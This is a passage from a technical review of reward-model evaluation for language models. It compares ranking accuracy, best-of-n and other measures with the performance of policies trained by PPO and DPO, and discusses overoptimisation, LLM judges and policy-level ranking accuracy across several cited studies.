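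With two responses per prompt, getting every sign right means a gap of zero on every prompt. The instance-dependent guarantee in Zhao and Jun's theorem therefore also applies to the worst-case gap, the measure they criticise for having only worst-case results.

The example with ten pairs shows where the improvement comes from. As explained earlier, APO's bound implies a gap of zero after about $\kappa d^2/\Delta_{\min}^2$ labels. That is about 51,000 here, ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming that no reward difference exceeds 1. A confidence bound for a finite pool of pairs, in place of one that covers every direction at once, removes a factor of $d$ and brings the number to about 5,000. Dividing the uncertainty by the margin reduces it to 447. These savings of about 10 and 11 times apply equally to the gap. (They concern only the $\rho^*$ term, which the warm-up far exceeds.)

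Zhao and Jun point out that the XY-optimal design, common in research on finding the best option, also divides the uncertainty by a margin. When $k=1$, Goldberger and Rudi's target is the best response, and their guarantee is instance-dependent and closer to its lower bound than Zhao and Jun's.

The bound on Dope's ranking loss also depends on the margins, although Zhao and Jun list that work among the worst-case results. It gives a bound on the gap too. The greedy policy returns response $k$ only if $k$ outscores the best response, so with scores as feedback the expected gap on prompt $i$ is at most

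$$\sum_{k\ge2}2\Delta_{i,1,k}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\Delta_{i,1,k}^2\,n}{8d}\Big).$$

This has the same exponent as the ranking bound and uses only the $K-1$ pairs that include the best response.

The experiments don't separate the two effects either. In Zhao and Jun's tests, every method chose from the same pool of pairs, so the advantage over D-optimal selection comes from how the greedy rule picks its pairs. Measuring the effect of the target would require running a margin-based method twice on longer lists, once for all the pairs and once for only those that include the best response, and then comparing the resulting reward models under best-of-n at several sample sizes.

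## Whether ranking accuracy predicts how the trained policy performs

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, because measuring it requires only a set of labeled pairs. The direct test is to train a policy on the reward model's scores and measure how good the policy's responses are, which takes far more resources. Several groups have run both tests on the same reward models to see how well ranking accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance. Each reward model provides only one data point, so even large experiments have small samples.

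### Ten reward models and a synthetic true reward

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated one of the ten as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it. Repeating this with each model as the true reward gave 90 pairs of a true reward and a proxy.

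They built policies from each reward model in two ways. One was best-of-n with 1,280 samples per prompt. The other was PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, with no KL penalty. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\hat\pi$ the policy optimised on the reward model, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised in the same way on the true reward. Their measure of success is

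$$\frac{J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the policy optimised with the reward model did as well as the one optimised with the true reward, and a negative value means optimisation made the policy worse. For best-of-n, both optimised policies choose from samples of the same size, so the shortfall from 1 is the average drawn gap divided by the largest possible gain.

Spearman's correlation between ranking accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's tau was 0.66 and 0.47. If there were no ties, the more accurate of two reward models would therefore have given the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% of the time with PPO. Policies from reward models with similar accuracy still differed a lot. (Accuracy doesn't depend on how widely the scores vary, but the speed of PPO training does.)

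These correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts performance in practice. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, and random label flips gave those models a wide range of accuracies. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on different amounts of clean data, accuracy predicted best-of-n performance much less well, possibly because the models were so similar. A developer choosing between reward models with accuracies of 71% and 72% is closer to this second case.

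How well accuracy predicted performance also depended on the choice of test pairs. For best-of-n, it predicted performance best when the preferred response came from the middle of the true ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it did so when the preferred response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that middling responses matter more for best-of-n because it optimises less aggressively than PPO.

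I doubt this explanation. Best-of-1,280 almost always returns a response from the top 1% of the reward model's scores, so the order of middling responses can hardly affect that choice directly. More likely, a reward model trained on cleaner labels orders both the middle and the top better, so its accuracy in the middle is a good sign of its accuracy elsewhere.

The kind of prompt also affects how well accuracy predicts performance. Under best-of-n, accuracy on math pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with performance on math prompts. Accuracy on the other four categories had correlations of 0.28 to 0.34 with math performance, except for code, where the correlation was lower. Under PPO, even math accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with math performance. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

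### Whole-order measures against the top choice

Wen and colleagues also used five responses per test prompt and compared several of the measures described earlier. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and policy performance.

| Measure on the test set | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
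| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| NDCG, gains from ranks | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The best-of-5 measure depends only on which of the five responses scores highest. It is that response's true reward minus the average, divided by the largest difference any choice could have given. In this experiment it predicted performance about as well as Kendall's tau, which uses the whole order. One would expect Kendall's tau to predict better, given Zhao and Jun's second complaint.

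The small differences in the table are probably noise. Without ties, Kendall's tau and accuracy on all ten pairs contain the same information, yet their correlations differ by 0.009 and 0.015. Only calibration error, which measures whether the score differences match the actual preference probabilities, does clearly worse than the other measures.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two helped every measure except calibration error, but they cost more to label. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses fixed, having more responses per prompt and fewer prompts was generally better. When they held the number of noisy pairwise comparisons fixed, extra responses per prompt helped best-of-n a little, with quickly diminishing returns, and gave no significant advantage for PPO. A developer who pays by the comparison therefore has little reason to collect long rankings for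 testing.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

A synthetic true reward leaves out most of what makes human preferences difficult. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used human votes instead. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine existing reward models. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model selected pairs of preferred and rejected responses from them. They then trained each copy on its reward model's pairs with Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO).

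Frick and colleagues then compared the nine trained policies and three unmodified models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous responses. They collected 12,190 votes, with about 2,000 involving each model, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to get an Arena Score for each policy. The 95% intervals extend about 10 points either side of each score.

They compared these scores with the reward models' results on 16,038 earlier human votes. The table shows results on the hard prompts in that set. The third column measures how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 language models matches the human ranking.

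| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Spearman's correlation over 20 language models | Arena Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
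| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

On the usual Elo scale, the best policy's 44-point lead over the worst means it would win about 56% of their comparisons. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178, so training with four of the nine reward models may have made it slightly worse, though the differences are within the margin of error.

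In this table, ranking accuracy has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with Arena Score, but with only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. How well a reward model ranks 20 language models is essentially uncorrelated with Arena Score ($-0.05$). Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks the language models best, but it has the lowest accuracy on individual responses and produced one of the weakest policies.

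Frick and colleagues applied Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau to the order of 20 language models, after averaging over many prompts. A reward model can learn which language models people like without being able to tell which of two responses to one prompt is better, and DPO needs the second ability. The result from Frick and colleagues is therefore not evidence against the two measures in general, and it doesn't bear on Kendall's tau computed over the responses to a single prompt.

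On the tasks with checkable answers described earlier, the reward models' average best-of-n results correlate with Arena Score at 0.59, and their pairwise accuracy correlates with it at 0.60. So this experiment, like the one by Wen and colleagues, gives no reason to prefer a pairwise measure to one based on the top choice. Frick and colleagues point out that the best-of-n measures may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation than DPO.

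The highest correlation they report, 0.80, is for a low quantile of a reward model's accuracies across categories such as math and coding, so it depends mostly on the weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak. This mildly supports looking at the worst case, though over broad categories rather than single prompts. But 0.80 is the highest of many correlations they compared, and the interval for nine reward models is still about 0.3 to 0.96.

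Frick and colleagues reported that, among the best reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the most popular benchmark of the time, were associated with trained policies that performed worse. Their own test also has a weakness, because NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours longer responses, reached 59.8% accuracy on the hard prompts, higher than three of the nine reward models. The correlations between Arena Scores and accuracy on human votes fell slightly when they adjusted the scores for style.

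### When the score rises and true quality falls

In overoptimisation, the reward-model score keeps rising during training, but true quality peaks and then declines. The earlier example with 1,000 responses behaves this way under best-of-n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect in 2022 by treating a large reward model's scores as the true quality and training smaller reward models on its labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that they found larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, but it persisted.

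Wen and colleagues worked out what ranking accuracy should imply about overoptimisation in the simplest case. Suppose each score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Let $\sigma_r^2$ be the variance of the true rewards and $\sigma_z^2$ the variance of the noise. If the policy's average score is $c$ above the overall average, its true reward is on average $dc$ above, where

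$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2}.$$

They express accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but the integral also has a closed form, which gives $d=\cos^2(\pi\cdot\text{accuracy})$. An accuracy of 65% gives $d=0.21$, and 90% gives 0.90. At 75%, $d=0.50$, so half of every increase in the score is real.

Under these assumptions $d$ stays the same however hard the policy optimises, so true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. True reward can fall only if there are errors of another kind, such as a few responses with scores that are far too high. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns under best-of-n. When they used one reward model as the true reward, true reward hardly fell for any of the others. When they used another, it fell for nearly all of them, although the accuracies were similar. A developer therefore can't tell from ranking accuracy when to stop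 optimising.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for test sets that predict the problem better. They start from the weak correlation between existing benchmarks and the performance of trained policies, and make three recommendations:

- The preferred and rejected responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness. Otherwise a reward model can pass by recognising a style.
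- Each reward model should face many comparisons, with a wide range of preferred and rejected responses.
- The responses should come from a variety of language models.

RewardMATH, an earlier benchmark by several of the same researchers, supports the first two. Introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, it compares a correct solution with many incorrect ones. Its scores correlated strongly with the results of the optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly.

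The evidence for the third recommendation is more mixed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, RewardBench's original responses, which came from several language models, predicted best-of-n performance better (0.75) than responses from any single model (0.64 to 0.70). For PPO, responses from the model they were training predicted performance slightly better than the original mix (0.65 against 0.61).

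Kim and colleagues also warn against choosing a benchmark only for how well it predicts overoptimisation. When a benchmark's correlation with overoptimisation was extremely high, its correlation with some kinds of downstream performance was lower. One possible reason is that a reward model can cause little overoptimisation because training on it barely changes the policy.

### Good agreement across prompts, poor choices within them

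Some ranking measures pool responses to different prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. It studies language models that act as judges, scoring each response from 0 to 100 much as a reward model would. The main test had 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each, three from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored them all, and the reference scores came from an earlier evaluation.

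GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts and responses, which many developers would find acceptable. But when it had to pick the best of four responses, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have made. It picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The reason is that some prompts get high scores for every response and others get low scores for every response. These differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation splits exactly into two parts:

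$$r=\sqrt{0.74\times0.81}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\;r_{\text{within}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the prompts' average scores, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average. Landesberg reports $r_{\text{within}}=0.27$, so the within-prompt part contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47. The other 0.41 would remain even if GPT-5 ordered the responses to each prompt at random, and it doesn't help best-of-n, which never compares responses to different prompts.

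Ties lowered GPT-5's agreement with the reference. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. Its agreement was 67.6% on pairs where the scores differed, but 55.2% on all pairs with ties counted as half right.

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raise both figures. The gain isn't dependable, because direct comparison did worse than scoring responses separately, with both judges he tried, in a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the cost of the comparisons.

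Ranking accuracy avoids the main flaw because each test pair comes from a single prompt, but easy pairs can still inflate it. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad fifth response to each prompt, agreement on pairs without ties rose from 67.6% to 88.2% and the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, even though GPT-5 had become no better at distinguishing the original four responses.

He repeated the main test with five judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

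| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranks the judges in the same order as their best-of-4 results, whereas the within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. With only five judges, this difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that the overall correlation may be adequate for choosing between judges, even though it overstates how useful each one is.

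Landesberg didn't train any policies. He expects weak within-prompt signals to slow reinforcement learning too, but presents this as an analogy. The result was even starker in a test with 24 prompts, where all the responses to a prompt came from one model. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge's choices achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement.

### Policies judged as rankers

A trained policy also ranks responses, because it gives each one a probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a policy gives the preferred response in a pair the higher probability. This is also called ranking accuracy, but it evaluates the policy rather than the reward model.

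They compared each policy with an ideal one. From the formula for the KL-regularised policy and the Bradley-Terry model, perfect training would give

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of people who prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. If $\alpha$ is 0.73 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last factor is about 21,000. The ideal policy then ranks the pair correctly unless the reference model makes the worse response more than 21,000 times as likely.

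Small differences in per-token likelihood compound over long texts. If two responses have 200 tokens each and one is 5% more likely per token, it is about 17,000 times as likely overall. The ideal policy's ranking accuracy can therefore be below 100%.

Chen and colleagues tested four public models, all trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. People tend to prefer longer responses, and a longer text usually has a lower total probability. After adjusting for length, accuracy was 53% or 54%. The ideal accuracy depends on $\beta$, so the researchers calculated it for a range of $\beta$ values. The models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the median ideal accuracy.

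The ideal figures may be too high, because the formula treats a preference as nearly certain when only a few people judge a pair and they all agree. Even so, an accuracy near 50% is low, and the training method explains much of it. DPO starts with a loss of 0.69 on every pair. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model makes the worse response $e^c$ times as likely as the better one, DPO corrects the order only when the loss on that pair falls to $\log(1+e^{-\beta c})$. With $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.31 for $c=10$ and 0.007 for $c=50$.

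DPO can lower the loss a lot while correcting the order of few misordered pairs. In one experiment, which used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on Anthropic's dialogues, fewer than 10% of the initially misordered training pairs had switched to the correct order by the time the validation loss was lowest.

Ranking accuracy measures how a policy ranks two texts that someone else wrote, but users see the text the policy itself writes. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using GPT-4 as the judge on 500 prompts. Both rose together early in training, but as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Ranking accuracy was therefore a useful guide to win rate only while the policy stayed close to the reference model. Their training experiments used one dataset, and the win-rate comparison used a single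 small model.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies contextual preference accuracy, which fits DPO better. This measure counts a pair as correct if training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other response. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the other 9%, and DPO changes these to 2% and 8%. The pair counts as correct, although the policy still ranks the worse response higher.

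Standard results on logistic loss connect contextual preference accuracy with the DPO loss. If the loss is at most $e$ above its lowest possible value, accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2e}$ below its highest possible value. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows a shortfall in accuracy of up to 14 percentage points. To guarantee a shortfall of no more than one point, the excess loss must be 0.00005 or less.

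Wills and colleagues' main result concerns preferences that no set of true rewards can produce. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three preferences, and a larger model won't help. They call the size of this inconsistency the triangle-curl, and prove upper and lower bounds on the extra loss it causes. Ranking accuracy need not fall, though, because scores that rank A above B and B above C still predict every majority preference.

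High contextual preference accuracy doesn't guarantee good responses either, as Wills and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, DPO could instead lower the two probabilities to 0.5% and 1%. The pair would still count as correct, but the policy would return other responses 98.5% of the time, and those might be worse than both of these.

### Separating the reward model from the training run

A poor policy doesn't prove that the reward model was poor, because training may have failed. When Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO, Spearman's correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. At 0.5, training could collapse. Their main experiment, which they say used the same reward models, gave a correlation of 0.61 with no penalty. The difference between 0.48 and 0.61 suggests how much the correlation can change for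 reasons unrelated to the reward models.

One response is to keep the training as simple as possible. *Personalized RewardBench* compares reward models by their results with both best-of-n and PPO, always starting from the same language model with only 0.5 billion parameters. This is meant to ensure that differences in performance come from the reward model and not from the policy's abilities. But the results still depend on the PPO settings, and a larger policy might find errors in the reward model that this one can't.

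Another response is to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient. The method generates a sequence of policies, each guaranteed to be better than the one before, and checks how well the reward model's preferences among them match that order. It also doesn't need the true reward. In tests on grid worlds and continuous control tasks, it was better than existing measures at judging reward models.

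This measure may be harder to use with language models. Frick and colleagues computed a similar one, the correlation between a reward model's ranking of 20 language models and a ranking from human votes. That correlation had almost no relationship with the quality of the policies they trained. The comparison isn't exact, because their 20 models weren't a sequence of steadily improving policies.

Ranking policies can also fail to reveal a badly overrated response. In the example with 1,000 responses, if a policy returns the worst response 0.1% of the time, the error raises its average score by only 0.001. The reward model could therefore rank a long sequence of such policies correctly. The error would matter only for a policy that returns that response often, and training on the reward model tends to produce such a policy.

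Researchers in robotics and games use a related measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines it using a version of Kendall's tau that compares a person's ranking of an agent's behaviour with the ranking that the reward function implies. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether the coefficient predicts which trained agents a vision-language model will prefer. The coefficient predicted clearly better than guessing only with about 100 or more recorded preferences, so the researchers concluded that it had probably helped little in their experiments.

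*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) nevertheless relies on this coefficient, because training an agent in its environments takes a lot of resources and finding an optimal policy is impractical. Its stated aim is to produce reward functions that agree with the true reward, not ones that can train policies. This leaves open whether a policy trained on such a reward function would perform well.
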